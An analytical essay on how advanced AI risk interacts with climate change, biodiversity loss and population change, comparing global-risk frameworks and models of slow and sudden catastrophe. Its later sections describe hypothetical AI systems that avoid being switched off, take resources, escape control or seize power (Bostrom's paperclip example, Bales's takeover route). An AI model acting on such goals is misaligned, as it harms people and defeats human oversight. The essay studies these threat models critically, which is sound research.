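# How risks from advanced AI combine with climate change, biodiversity loss and population change

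## What makes a global risk slow and hard to reverse

Global catastrophic risks are events or processes that could do severe harm worldwide. Researchers usually include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, climate change, biodiversity loss and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some lists also include population change, meaning rapid growth in some countries and ageing and decline in others. Much of the research covers these risks one at a time. A smaller part covers how they affect one another, such as whether a society strained by heat and failed harvests would cope worse with dangerous AI, or whether AI could make up for a shrinking workforce. Some frameworks group AI, climate change, biodiversity loss and population change together as risks that build slowly and are hard to reverse. Judging that grouping requires clear definitions of "slow" and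 "hard to reverse".

Researchers have not settled on one definition of a global catastrophic risk. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the field, gives three criteria, any of which is enough: a sudden disaster beyond the power of governments and companies to control, significant harm on a global scale such as a large and sudden fall in population, or the failure of critical global systems. Some authors instead set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today. Two of the book's three criteria include the word "sudden", so a danger that does its damage over sixty years fits its definition poorly unless it ends in a collapse.

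An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Beard and colleagues note that the second half of that definition depends on assumptions about which futures are desirable, and they suggest treating extinction risk as a separate category.

Risk analysts also break a disaster down into parts. The hazard is the harmful process, exposure is the people and systems in its path, and vulnerability is how easily they are damaged. Response capacity is the ability of governments and societies to notice, prevent, contain and recover from harm. *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018), published by the International Risk Governance Center (IRGC), gives an example from Southeast Asia, where commercial shrimp farming destroyed coastal mangrove forests. When the 2004 tsunami struck, the cleared areas suffered heavy loss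 of life and property, while areas that had kept their mangroves lost less. The tsunami was the hazard in both places, but shrimp farming had made the cleared areas more vulnerable to it.

*Hazards with escalation potential*, a 2023 brief from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and its partners, uses the same vocabulary for hazards that escalate into global catastrophes. These hazards tend to affect several systems at once and exceed existing response capacity.

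Advanced AI risk covers misuse (for example, people using capable systems to make weapons or attack computer networks), loss of control (operators being unable to stop systems from pursuing unintended goals) and gradual social damage, in which many smaller harms undermine work, trust or public institutions. These risks may develop at different speeds, and researchers disagree about whether AI is a slow risk at all.

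### Slow build-up, delayed harm and irreversibility

People often use "slow" to cover three different properties. A risk builds up slowly when its causes accumulate over years or decades. Its harm is delayed when the damage appears well after the cause. It is irreversible when the damage would remain long after the cause was removed.

Any of these can occur without the others. The debt behind the 2008 financial crisis built up over years and the harm came suddenly, but most economies eventually recovered. A worker who breathes in asbestos for a few months may become permanently ill thirty years later. A large asteroid impact would be fast but could still be irreversible. The Aral Sea in Central Asia shrank slowly from the 1960s onwards, after irrigation projects diverted its two main rivers, and the harm was visible as it happened.

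Slow build-up gives governments time to act, but delayed effects hide the need to, and irreversibility makes the consequences of acting late worse. A risk with all three features is therefore hard to manage. Whether a change is irreversible also depends on the time span considered. A forest that takes 300 years to grow back recovers on a geological timescale, but not within a farmer's lifetime.

### Stocks, thresholds and hysteresis

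A stock is any quantity that accumulates, such as water in a bath, debt or a gas in the air. It follows one rule:

stock next year = stock this year + inflow − outflow

A stock grows as long as inflow exceeds outflow, even while inflow is falling. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The stock starts at 1,000 units and has been growing by 30 a year, with 40 flowing in and 10 flowing out.

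| Yearly inflow | Yearly outflow | Stock after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no change) | 10 | 1,300 |
| 20 (halved) | 10 | 1,100 |
| 10 (cut by three quarters) | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 (cut by seven eighths) | 10 | 950 |

When a stock's inflow is four times its outflow, halving the inflow only slows the stock's growth. Cutting the inflow by three quarters holds the stock at its current level, so any harm that depends on that level continues.

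In many real systems the outflow rises with the stock. Suppose 1% of the stock drains away each year, and a government halves the inflow at once, from 40 units a year to 20. The stock then moves toward 2,000, the level at which the outflow is also 20. If it starts at 1,000, it reaches 1,500 after about 69 years and keeps rising toward double its starting level, despite the cut.

Stocks explain delay but not sudden collapse, which requires a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state under its own momentum. The usual picture, which IRGC takes from the ecologist Marten Scheffer, is a ball resting in one of two cups with a ridge between them. A shock can knock the ball over the ridge, or a change in some underlying condition can reshape the cups until the first no longer holds the ball. If a slow change lowers the ridge, a smaller shock can also knock the ball over it.

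Hysteresis means that the threshold for reversing a change differs from the one that triggered it, so returning the cause to its earlier level may not undo the effect. A shallow lake might turn murky when the yearly load of fertiliser reaches 80 units, and clear again only when the load falls below 40 (invented numbers again). If farmers raise the load to 85 and then cut it to 75, the lake will stay murky, although it was clear at 75 on the way up.

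A short textbook equation shows the same behaviour:

dx/dt = c + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and c is the outside pressure on it. When c is between about −0.385 and +0.385, the system has two stable states, one low and one high, and which one it is in depends on its history. If c rises slowly past +0.385, the low state disappears and x jumps from about −0.58 to about 1.15. x then stays in the high state even if c returns to zero, and drops back only once c falls below −0.385. In the extreme case, the change is fully irreversible, either because people cannot bring c past the return threshold or because what they want back no longer exists.

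Irrigation upstream still takes much of the Aral Sea's water, and the northern part of the lake regained water and fish after Kazakhstan completed a dam in 2005. IRGC's account of the lake as a system that could not go back even after the cause was gone is therefore too simple. Northern cod off Newfoundland is probably a better example. Canada closed the fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed. It allowed limited commercial fishing inshore in the late 1990s, stopped that again in 2003, and formally ended the moratorium only in 2024, with the stock still far below its old size. Even in this case, scarce food and continued small catches may account for part of the slow recovery, and a second stable state is hard to prove.

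Scientists rarely know where a threshold lies, so some set precautionary limits instead. The best known are the planetary boundaries, which mark a safe zone for nine processes that keep the Earth system stable. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* reports that seven of the nine are now outside that zone, most recently ocean acidification. A crossed boundary is evidence of rising danger, but it does not show that a tipping point has been passed.

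### Carbon dioxide, species and population

Atmospheric carbon dioxide is the standard example of a stock. Its monthly average at Mauna Loa in Hawaii first went above 430 parts per million in May 2025, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, compared with about 280 before industrialisation. Oceans and plants absorb roughly half of what people emit each year, so suddenly halving emissions would nearly stop the rise at first. This makes carbon dioxide a somewhat less severe case than the table above. But the absorption would weaken as oceans and plants adjusted to the higher concentration in the air. Once net emissions reach zero, temperatures stay roughly level for centuries instead of falling.

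Extinction is strictly irreversible, because new species take far longer to evolve than any human plan lasts. In its October 2025 Red List update, the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed 172,620 species and classed 48,646 of them, about 28%, as threatened with extinction. The assessed species are a small and uneven sample of all life, so the percentage can't be applied to the rest. Extinction can also lag behind habitat loss, because a species can survive for decades in a patch of habitat too small to sustain it. Ecologists call these pending losses an extinction debt.

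Population momentum is the tendency of a population to keep growing or shrinking after birth rates reach replacement level, because of its age structure. Suppose an invented country has 300 people under 30, 200 aged 30 to 59 and 100 aged 60 to 89, everyone lives to 90, and each generation from now on has exactly as many children as it has members. The population grows from 600 to 800 after thirty years and to 900 after sixty. If the ages were reversed, with 100 young people and 300 old, the same birth rate would shrink the population from 600 to 400 and then to 300. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, and in its 2024 projections the United Nations attributed about four fifths of the growth it expected by 2054 to momentum. Population momentum doesn't depend on crossing a threshold. Population changes slowly because people take decades to grow up, and neither growth nor decline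 is a catastrophe in itself.

### The IRGC's slow-developing catastrophic risks

IRGC made the most direct attempt to treat such dangers as one class. In August 2011 it brought a small group of scientists and policymakers to Venice to discuss what it called slow-developing catastrophic risks. A concept note by Len Fisher, *Preparing for Future Catastrophes*, followed in 2013, and then a second workshop in Zurich that June. Anjali Nursimulu's review followed in 2015.

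*Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks* (Nursimulu, 2015) defines these risks as ones whose development, "though hardly discernible at first or by non-experts, may lead to critical transitions", with possibly catastrophic loss of life or money. A critical transition, or regime shift, is a system's move from one stable state to another. The definition requires a slow build-up and a threshold, but it leaves open whether the change can be reversed. Population ageing fits it poorly because ageing is easy to see and has no obvious tipping point. At the Venice workshop, IRGC had used "catastrophe" for any tipping point or collapse, whether the change was good or bad, whereas the 2015 definition refers to deaths and economic losses.

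Fisher's note was pessimistic about prevention. IRGC's *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences*, a summary of the project, describes such risks as inevitable because the potential for them is part of how complex societies and ecosystems work. It presents resilience as the best and often the only way to cope. This is plausible for these risks as a class but a poor guide to individual cases. For example, the thinning of the ozone layer was a slow and delayed danger, but governments agreed to phase out the chemicals causing it, and the layer is recovering.

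The main idea behind early-warning signals is critical slowing down, the subject of Global Tipping Points' *Theory of critical slowing down* (2023). A system close to a threshold takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In the equation given earlier, a small disturbance to the low state dies away at a rate of 2 per unit of time when the pressure c is zero. The rate falls to about 0.86 at c = 0.3 and to zero at the threshold. Observers who don't know where the threshold is can still look for signs in the record that the system is approaching it, because fluctuations grow larger and successive readings become more alike.

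This method has practical limits as a warning. It needs a long and fairly clean series of measurements, it does not show when a system will tip, and a big enough shock can tip a system that has shown no sign of slowing. IRGC conceded in its account of the Zurich workshop that complexity and noise make both the timing and the impact of regime shifts difficult to predict.

Nursimulu argues that governments neglect these risks because the danger is not imminent and its consequences are uncertain. The 2018 guidelines, which grew partly out of the same project but cover the wider class of systemic risks (failures that spread through a whole system), add several more reasons. People expect a cause to be close to its effect in time and space. Responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody has the authority to act on the whole system. Each party gains in the short run by leaving the cost of prevention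 to others. People also learn by trial and error, and in a system with a tipping point, a mistake keeps bringing benefits until that point arrives. By then the damage is too great or the lesson comes too late to use. A fishing fleet with good catches every year, for example, gets no signal to stop. This last reason depends on a threshold more than the others do, and it explains little where damage grows in proportion to the cause.

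AI hardly appears in this IRGC material. The worked examples in the 2018 guidelines are the financial crisis, the Aral Sea, the depletion of fish stocks, changes in personal transport and the planetary boundaries, and a comparison table adds pandemics, cyber-security and climate change. The closest example to AI is automated driving, which IRGC discusses as a disruption to taxi drivers, parking operators and garages. IRGC's summaries of the 2013 note and the 2015 review don't mention AI either, but they are too brief to include most of the documents' examples. Anyone who classifies advanced AI as a slow-developing catastrophic risk is extending the concept beyond IRGC's main examples, and has to show that AI has the build-up and the threshold that the definition requires.

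## Frameworks that list AI beside climate, nature and population

IRGC's main examples of slow catastrophe do not include AI, but other organisations and researchers list it alongside climate change and ecological collapse. They differ in their criteria for including a risk, what they mean by AI, and whether they include population. Some explain how the risks affect one another, while others only assert that they do.

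The longest series comes from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit that the financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012. It published Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) and began a regular report the following year. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) ends with a chapter on how the risks intersect, and *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022) has chapters on AI, climate, ecological collapse and global population size. The 2026 edition covers only five risks and omits population. It came out on 15 December 2025, according to Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025).

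*Facing disaster* (Torres, 2018) sorts the greatest dangers of the century into three "Great Challenges". *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (Kuhlemann, 2019), published in the same issue of the journal *Foresight*, separates "sexy" catastrophic risks from "unsexy" ones. The 2023 brief on escalating hazards by UNDRR, the International Science Council and others starts from an existing catalogue of hazards. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway" AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats, according to a column by the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh in *Arab News*.

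| Framework | What admits a risk | AI | Population | Links between risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | It could lead to the end of civilisation, and people can do something about it | An emerging risk | Left off the list, but discussed as an underlying trend | A four-page chapter |
| Torres, 2018 | It could alone cause a significant loss of future value | Misaligned systems that surpass people in every cognitive domain | Not one of the three challenges | Further issues that could complicate the three challenges |
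| Kuhlemann, 2019 | No entry test; a contrast between two kinds of risk | Fits the dramatic kind if the harm is sudden | Overpopulation, as the most neglected risk | Overpopulation at the core of gradual risks |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2021 | Historical evidence and scientific data | An emerging risk | A passing mention of growth in the foreword | Mechanisms linking climate, ecosystems, pandemics and nuclear weapons |
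| Global Challenges Foundation, 2022 | The same wording as in 2021 | Misuse, and systems smarter than people | A full chapter, mostly about growth | Growth as a pressure on ecosystems |
| UNDRR, 2023 | Experts agree that it could escalate | A driver of other hazards and an existential risk in itself | Not among the hazard types | Mechanisms and a diagram |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | It could threaten a large part of humanity on several continents | Military decision-making | No chapter | Mostly within the environment and within security |
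| Guterres, 2026 | No stated threshold | "Runaway" AI | Not named; inequality is | Described as interlocking |

### What gets a risk onto the list

Pamlin and Armstrong set the most explicit rules for choosing risks. They look for risks whose impact is "infinite" for practical purposes, meaning the end of human civilisation or possibly of all human life. They take as their historical model LA-602, the document in which Manhattan Project scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Their twelve risks include extreme climate change, ecological catastrophe and AI, as well as less familiar ones such as global system collapse and future bad global governance.

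They exclude a danger if its impact is too limited, if nothing useful can be done about it, or if another entry already covers it. They leave out chemical pollution for its limited impact, and a nearby gamma-ray burst (an intense flash of radiation from space) because people could do nothing useful about it, however deadly it would be. A danger missing from the list is therefore not necessarily smaller than those on it.

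The Global Challenges Foundation's later selection rule is much looser. In both the 2021 and 2022 editions, the foundation says it combined historical evidence and scientific data to choose ten key risks, which it sorts into current risks from human action, natural catastrophes and emerging risks. Only the 2022 edition has a population chapter, although the wording is the same in both years and population fits none of the three categories. The stated rule therefore doesn't explain why the editors added the chapter.

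UNDRR and its partners started with a catalogue of 302 hazards, from flash floods to invasive species, and asked experts which ones could escalate into a global catastrophe. After dropping hazards with fewer than five answers, they selected the ten with the highest share of yes answers. All 26 people who answered about international armed conflict thought it could escalate. For flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no.

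This measures agreement among experts, not how likely or harmful a hazard is. A hazard with five answers, all yes, would rank above one with 95 yeses out of 100 (invented numbers). Oddly, harmful algal blooms and hazards from internet-connected devices made the top ten, but biodiversity loss, which was also in the catalogue, did not. UNDRR notes that the experts disagreed a lot about environmental hazards.

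AI and climate change were not among the ten either. Respondents said they were missing from the catalogue, and UNDRR added them as processes that create or worsen other hazards. UNDRR may well be right to do so, but the survey did not score either of them against the other hazards, so its agreement rates can't support placing AI beside climate change.

Torres instead requires each challenge to be enough by itself to cause a significant loss of expected value in the future. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely extinction and a likely but smaller loss can both qualify. The first challenge is environmental degradation, which combines climate change and biodiversity loss. The second is the spread of destructive power through technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the third is misaligned AI, meaning systems whose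 values conflict with people's.

Guterres's list is a political statement of priorities, and his priorities have changed. In *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report that UNDRR quotes, he warned of nuclear weapons, technological advances, climate change and diseases that pass from animals to people. He has since listed inequality alongside AI and climate change. Rafizadeh supports its inclusion by noting that the richest tenth of people hold about 75% of the world's wealth and the poorest half about 2%. These figures show that inequality is extreme, but not how it would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. Inequality fits better as a risk factor, and Rafizadeh himself describes it as a threat multiplier.

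### From superintelligence to military software

The frameworks use "AI" to refer to different dangers. Torres means systems that surpass people in every cognitive domain and have the wrong values. The 2022 edition of the Foundation's report also discusses human extinction. It describes two main routes to disaster, deliberate misuse and a system that is very good at a task its designers specified badly. The report treats the harms of existing software, such as biased hiring tools and social media algorithms that spread false news, as early signs of the harm more capable systems might do.

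Some of that chapter is out of date. It describes AI programs as able to perform only the narrow tasks they were trained for, which is no longer accurate. It also cites a survey in which the median expert gave roughly a 50% chance that AI could do most tasks as well as a person by 2050. In the introductions to the 2021 and 2022 editions, the Foundation said that AI might not seem an immediate concern but urged early action, arguing that governments had responded to climate change too late.

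By 2026 the Foundation had narrowed the subject to AI in military decision-making. Armed forces use decision-support systems to analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. These systems can behave unpredictably in situations their training data did not cover, and an enemy can feed them false data or hack them. They also speed up operations, which leaves commanders less time to question a recommendation.

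The chapter presents the use of AI in nuclear command and early warning as the gravest risk it covers. A false alarm could prompt a launch. A government might also lose confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike, which would give it a reason to fire early in a crisis.

In this account, the catastrophe is a war, and AI is a risk factor because it makes that war more likely or harder to stop. Torres's misaligned superintelligence is a hazard in its own right. UNDRR describes AI in both roles. AI could worsen tensions between states or help someone engineer a pathogen, and it could also pose an existential risk by itself.

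Comparing "AI" across the reports therefore means comparing different things. The Foundation's change of focus does not show that it now considers other AI dangers less serious. It works mainly on international law and institutions, and states are already negotiating on military AI. In November 2024, for example, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to two, and the full Assembly adopted it the following month.

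### Too many people or too few

Pamlin and Armstrong left population growth off their list. They considered it important for climate change and ecological catastrophe, but "without direct large-scale impacts of its own". They placed it in a chapter on underlying trends, along with poverty, technological development and demographic change.

This reasoning is hard to reconcile with another passage in their summary. They write that none of the twelve risks is likely to lead directly to an infinite impact, and that some physically could not. They include those risks because each could destabilise societies and ecosystems enough for an infinite impact to follow. If indirect routes count for the others, it is not obvious why population growth should be excluded for lacking a direct one. The best defence of excluding it is that this avoids double counting. Climate change can kill people through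 heat and failed harvests, while population growth does most of its damage through risks already on the list.

The Global Challenges Foundation made the opposite choice in its 2022 edition. Its chapter on population begins with the growth from about 1.6 billion people in 1900 to 8 billion in 2022. It calls this growth an existential risk "in a weak sense", because it could contribute to ecological collapse and so help destroy humanity's long-term potential. The chapter does not claim that growth could cause extinction, or even that growth alone would make it impossible to feed everyone.

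The chapter is inconsistent about where the side effects of population growth would fall. It first argues that they will be concentrated in poorer countries, where most of the growth will occur, but two pages later it places most of them in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. The first statement may refer to damage, which people in poor countries often suffer more of, and the second to consumption, which is higher in rich countries, but the chapter doesn't separate the two.

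Using the UN's 2019 projections, the Foundation expected a world population of 9.7 billion in 2050 and about 10.9 billion in 2100. In its 2024 projections, the UN expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline. Growth remains likely for decades, but the newer projections give less support to a framework that treats it as a problem for the whole century.

Kuhlemann argues most directly for treating overpopulation as a catastrophic risk. She argues that researchers neglect it because it is complex and because cognitive biases and overconfidence limit what they can imagine. The "creeping normalcy" in her title is the tendency to accept a large change when it arrives in small steps. *Guest editorial*, the introduction to that issue of *Foresight*, argues that fast and dramatic scenarios, some of them close to science fiction, can distract people from gradual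 emergencies already under way.

Her distinction separates risks that other frameworks group together. A sudden AI takeover would be a dramatic risk, while population growth and the gradual loss of species would be gradual ones. If AI systems slowly weakened public trust, that would probably be a gradual risk too, so AI could appear in both categories.

Other groups share Kuhlemann's concern about population growth. The Commission for the Human Future is an Australian group of scientists and citizens. According to Population Matters, which campaigns on population growth, the Commission listed overpopulation among ten catastrophic threats, along with climate change and biodiversity loss.

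Governments, however, have hardly ignored the subject. The 2022 edition reports what 192 countries wanted from their birth rates in 2016:

| Policy on fertility | All countries | Europe | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it | 28% | 66% | 4% |
| Lower it | 42% | 0% | 83% |

Most of the remaining countries wanted to keep fertility where it was or had no official policy. These figures weaken the claim of neglect, at least outside the research field that Kuhlemann criticises. Past programmes to reduce population growth led to serious human rights abuses, including in India and China, which the same chapter suggests is another reason for caution about the topic. Researchers may avoid it because of that history as well as through bias or a lack of imagination.

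The table also shows why "demographic risk" is ambiguous. In 2016, most African governments saw too many births as the problem, while most European governments saw too few. Concerns about population decline are usually more about age structure than size, because a growing share of older people can leave fewer workers to support them. A fall in fertility would therefore count as lower risk in a framework about overpopulation but higher risk in one about ageing.

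Both concerns can be reasonable, because countries differ. Rapid growth can strain schools and water supplies in one country while another struggles to staff its hospitals. But when a list includes "population" without a direction, readers can't tell whether a given change makes the risk larger or smaller. The direction also matters for AI, because software that replaces workers would have different effects in an ageing country than in one with many young people looking for jobs.

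### Shared scale, shared neglect and causal links

A list can be useful for showing that several risks are large enough to deserve similar attention. One of the thresholds in the UNDRR brief, a death toll of a tenth of humanity, excludes even very serious disasters. It is roughly 40 to 130 times the estimated 6 to 20 million deaths from COVID-19. But because a threshold sets only a minimum, two risks above it may still differ greatly in size and probability.

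Comparing the risks on a list can also reveal gaps in preparation. In January 2025 astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at 1.3%, above the 1% threshold for an international warning, so the UN notified all its member states. The estimate rose to 3.1% and then fell to 0.004% by late February. The 2026 edition contrasts this response with the lack of any comparable system for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, which the Foundation considers far more likely.

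The comparison isn't quite fair, since 2024 YR4 is only about 60 metres across. An impact could have caused severe damage up to 80 kilometres away, but not a global catastrophe. Still, governments have agreed a procedure for a regional danger from space but have none for a much larger danger on Earth.

Agreement between lists is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Global Challenges Foundation published half of the eight frameworks compared here and the same small research community contributed to several of them. The choice of risks also depends on who chooses them. *What could go wrong?*, a collection of catastrophe lists, notes that groups of experts sometimes focus on quite different kinds of events.

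Listing two risks together does not show that one affects the other. The 2026 edition includes both asteroids and ecological collapse. A large impact would damage ecosystems, but ecological damage would not change an asteroid's orbit. To show an interaction, an author needs to explain which risk affects the other and how, and preferably by how much.

The 2021 edition comes closer to this than the Foundation's other reports. In one of its examples, people clear wild land for farming and come into contact with animals and insects that carry unfamiliar diseases. An outbreak then overwhelms health services and weakens trust in government, which raises the risk of conflict. In another, countries that turn to nuclear power to cut emissions gain technology that could also help them build weapons. Drought, food shortages and migration could worsen disputes between states that already have nuclear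 arms.

These mechanisms are plausible and partly testable, but they are not estimates of how much a given amount of forest clearance or warming raises the risk of a pandemic or a war. None of them involves AI. The chapter refers more generally to disruptive technologies from the private sector as something existing institutions fail to manage.

The case for interconnection is weaker in the 2026 edition. In *Forward*, the report's opening letter, Orback (2026) calls all the report's risks "deeply interconnected" and says the chapter on Earth system stability describes these connections. That chapter explains how climate, oceans, forests and ice affect one another, and adds that environmental decline makes disease, displacement and conflict more likely. It does not discuss AI, nuclear weapons or asteroids.

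The report's conclusion describes some interactions among climate change, biodiversity loss and competition for resources in the environmental sphere, and among nuclear weapons, cyber operations and space systems in the security sphere. The Foundation then argues that ineffective governance, weak accountability and poor coordination between states underlie most of the report's subjects.

That may be true, but it is a different kind of connection. If forest clearance causes pandemics, protecting forests reduces both risks, but a better climate treaty will not make military AI safer just because weak treaties hamper the control of both carbon emissions and military AI. Broader reform of international institutions might help with both, but the evidence for that would have to come from how the institutions work, not from the two risks appearing on the same list.

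Rafizadeh gives more specific reasons for connecting Guterres's three threats. Climate damage hurts poor people most, who have the least means to cope with it, and AI could concentrate wealth and power and displace workers in lower-income economies. He therefore connects both climate change and AI to inequality, but the only direct link he draws between the two is that AI could contribute to climate solutions.

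UNDRR's brief has a similar gap. It describes how climate change disrupts food systems and makes pandemics more likely, and how AI could worsen wars and help people create pathogens. But it links climate change to AI risk only through the general point that climate damage makes infrastructure more expensive to maintain and leaves societies less able to deal with unrelated dangers.

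## Whether AI is a slow risk

Under IRGC's definition, a slow-developing catastrophic risk must build up slowly and have a threshold. In most accounts of AI catastrophe, however, a very capable system escapes human control before anyone can respond. More recently, several researchers have described slower routes, in which AI does damage over years by weakening the institutions people rely on. Whether AI counts as a slow risk like climate change depends on which of these routes are realistic, and more than one may be.

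### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) distinguishes sudden from gradual existential risk. Under its "decisive hypothesis", existential risk from AI is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event. The hypothesis usually involves a superintelligence, a system more capable than people, and rests on two premises from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is that a system with any level of intelligence can have any final goal. The second is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain usable material.

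Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. No single system has to be superintelligent or seek power. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are each minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

She compares the two hypotheses using systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance starts, spreads through connected systems, grows and pushes the whole system into a different state.

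| Stage | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing local harm |
| Spread | Quickly, into almost every major system | Through particular parts of the economy, politics or the armed forces |
| Growth | Each gain in resources makes the next gain easier, and nothing checks it | Harms worsen one another while society's ability to correct them shrinks |
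| Final collapse | The superintelligence causes it directly | A further shock hits a society that is already fragile |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then personalised propaganda and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop pathogens. Democratic governments as well as authoritarian ones monitor their citizens, who censor themselves in response. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. The collapse then happens in five steps:

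1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts disrupt essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. Protests and riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems that used to make small errors make larger ones in the turmoil, which damages healthcare and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

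This scenario doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. To show that the earlier decline mattered, someone would have to compare the effects of the same attack on a society with and without that decline. She calls for computer simulations, which could be used for this comparison, but does not run any.

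It is also hard to show that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but not that it would last, since most economies have recovered.

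The comparison with greenhouse gases has limits too. Carbon dioxide is a single quantity that scientists can measure in the air, whereas propaganda, unemployment and hacking have no common unit. People can also partly repair the damage from each of these. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical threshold, so her paper gives better reasons to expect a slow build-up than a tipping point.

### Bales's polycrisis model

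*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a related danger with more concrete mechanisms. A polycrisis is a set of causally linked crises that do more harm together than they would separately. A threat model explores how something could go wrong. Bales compares his threat model to NASA's work on mission failures, where engineers look for plausible failures without claiming they will happen.

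He starts with three assumptions, which he does not argue for:

- Power remains spread among many people and institutions, so nobody can defy the rest of the world with impunity.
- AI speeds up social change, but slowly enough for people to keep up, at least with AI tools and more agile institutions.
- AI agents (systems that carry out tasks independently) become common, but none pursues a goal without limit, as the paperclip maker does.

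The assumption about pace matters most for whether AI is a slow risk. Bales asks what could happen if society has time to react, so his paper isn't evidence that society will have that time.

Bales's model consists of three claims, which he labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. HARMS is the claim that AI will do several distinct kinds of damage. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and higher unemployment, and concentration of wealth and power. He notes that the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Damage on that scale is serious but far short of a catastrophe, so much of the argument depends on INTERACTION, the claim that the harms combined will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects.

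Bales could have argued for this one pair of harms at a time. He concentrates instead on a more general mechanism, in which some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- **Social contract.** Unemployment and inequality push more people to compete for elite positions. Those who fail may try to overthrow the existing elite, with support from people who feel left behind.
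- **Exhaustion.** Dealing with AI harms uses up money, staff and attention. COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks, and repeated disasters can leave people too tired to prepare for the next.
- **Elite inaction.** Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to act have less reason to.
- **Poor information.** Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

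CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales gives three ways this could happen. The first is extreme concentration of power, which could leave dictators, monopolies or a few countries in lasting control, with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to protect them. The second is systemic control loss, in which competition pushes organisations to hand more decisions to AI, until the systems shape society by pursuing narrow interests or crude targets such as economic output. The third is takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves.

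The routes seem to conflict, because a weakened government seems unlikely to become an all-powerful dictatorship. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that a state could weaken first, making a coup easier.

He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence, and interactions that reduce harm. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. This is reasonable for exploring how things could go badly wrong, but it means he hasn't shown that the interactions would be harmful on balance. He claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely.

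He also leaves out AI's effects on the climate, as he says in a note. A reader could add climate change to the model as another strain on response capacity, but Bales does not make that argument.

The takeover route makes Kasirzadeh's distinction less sharp. AI systems that would fail to take over a well-run society might succeed in one where power is concentrated and AI already makes most important decisions. Slow decline would then make a sudden disaster more likely, which corresponds to lowering the ridge in IRGC's ball-and-cup picture.

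### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe that requires neither a collapse nor any AI system trying to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people because people influence them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both need human work and so can't neglect people entirely. In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%.

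If AI can do most work better or more cheaply, people lose the influence they have because their work is needed. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Income moves from workers to whoever owns or controls the AI, so households can buy less and businesses have less reason to produce for them. A government that raises most of its taxes from AI profits depends less on its citizens and has less incentive to represent them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

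The argument about culture is similar. Harmful ideologies have always needed human communities to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers, that limit would no longer apply.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

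Early results could be misleading. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the first stage of automation, then collapse before automation is complete. A government watching wages would see good news for years, like a fishing fleet whose catches stay high until the fish stock fails.

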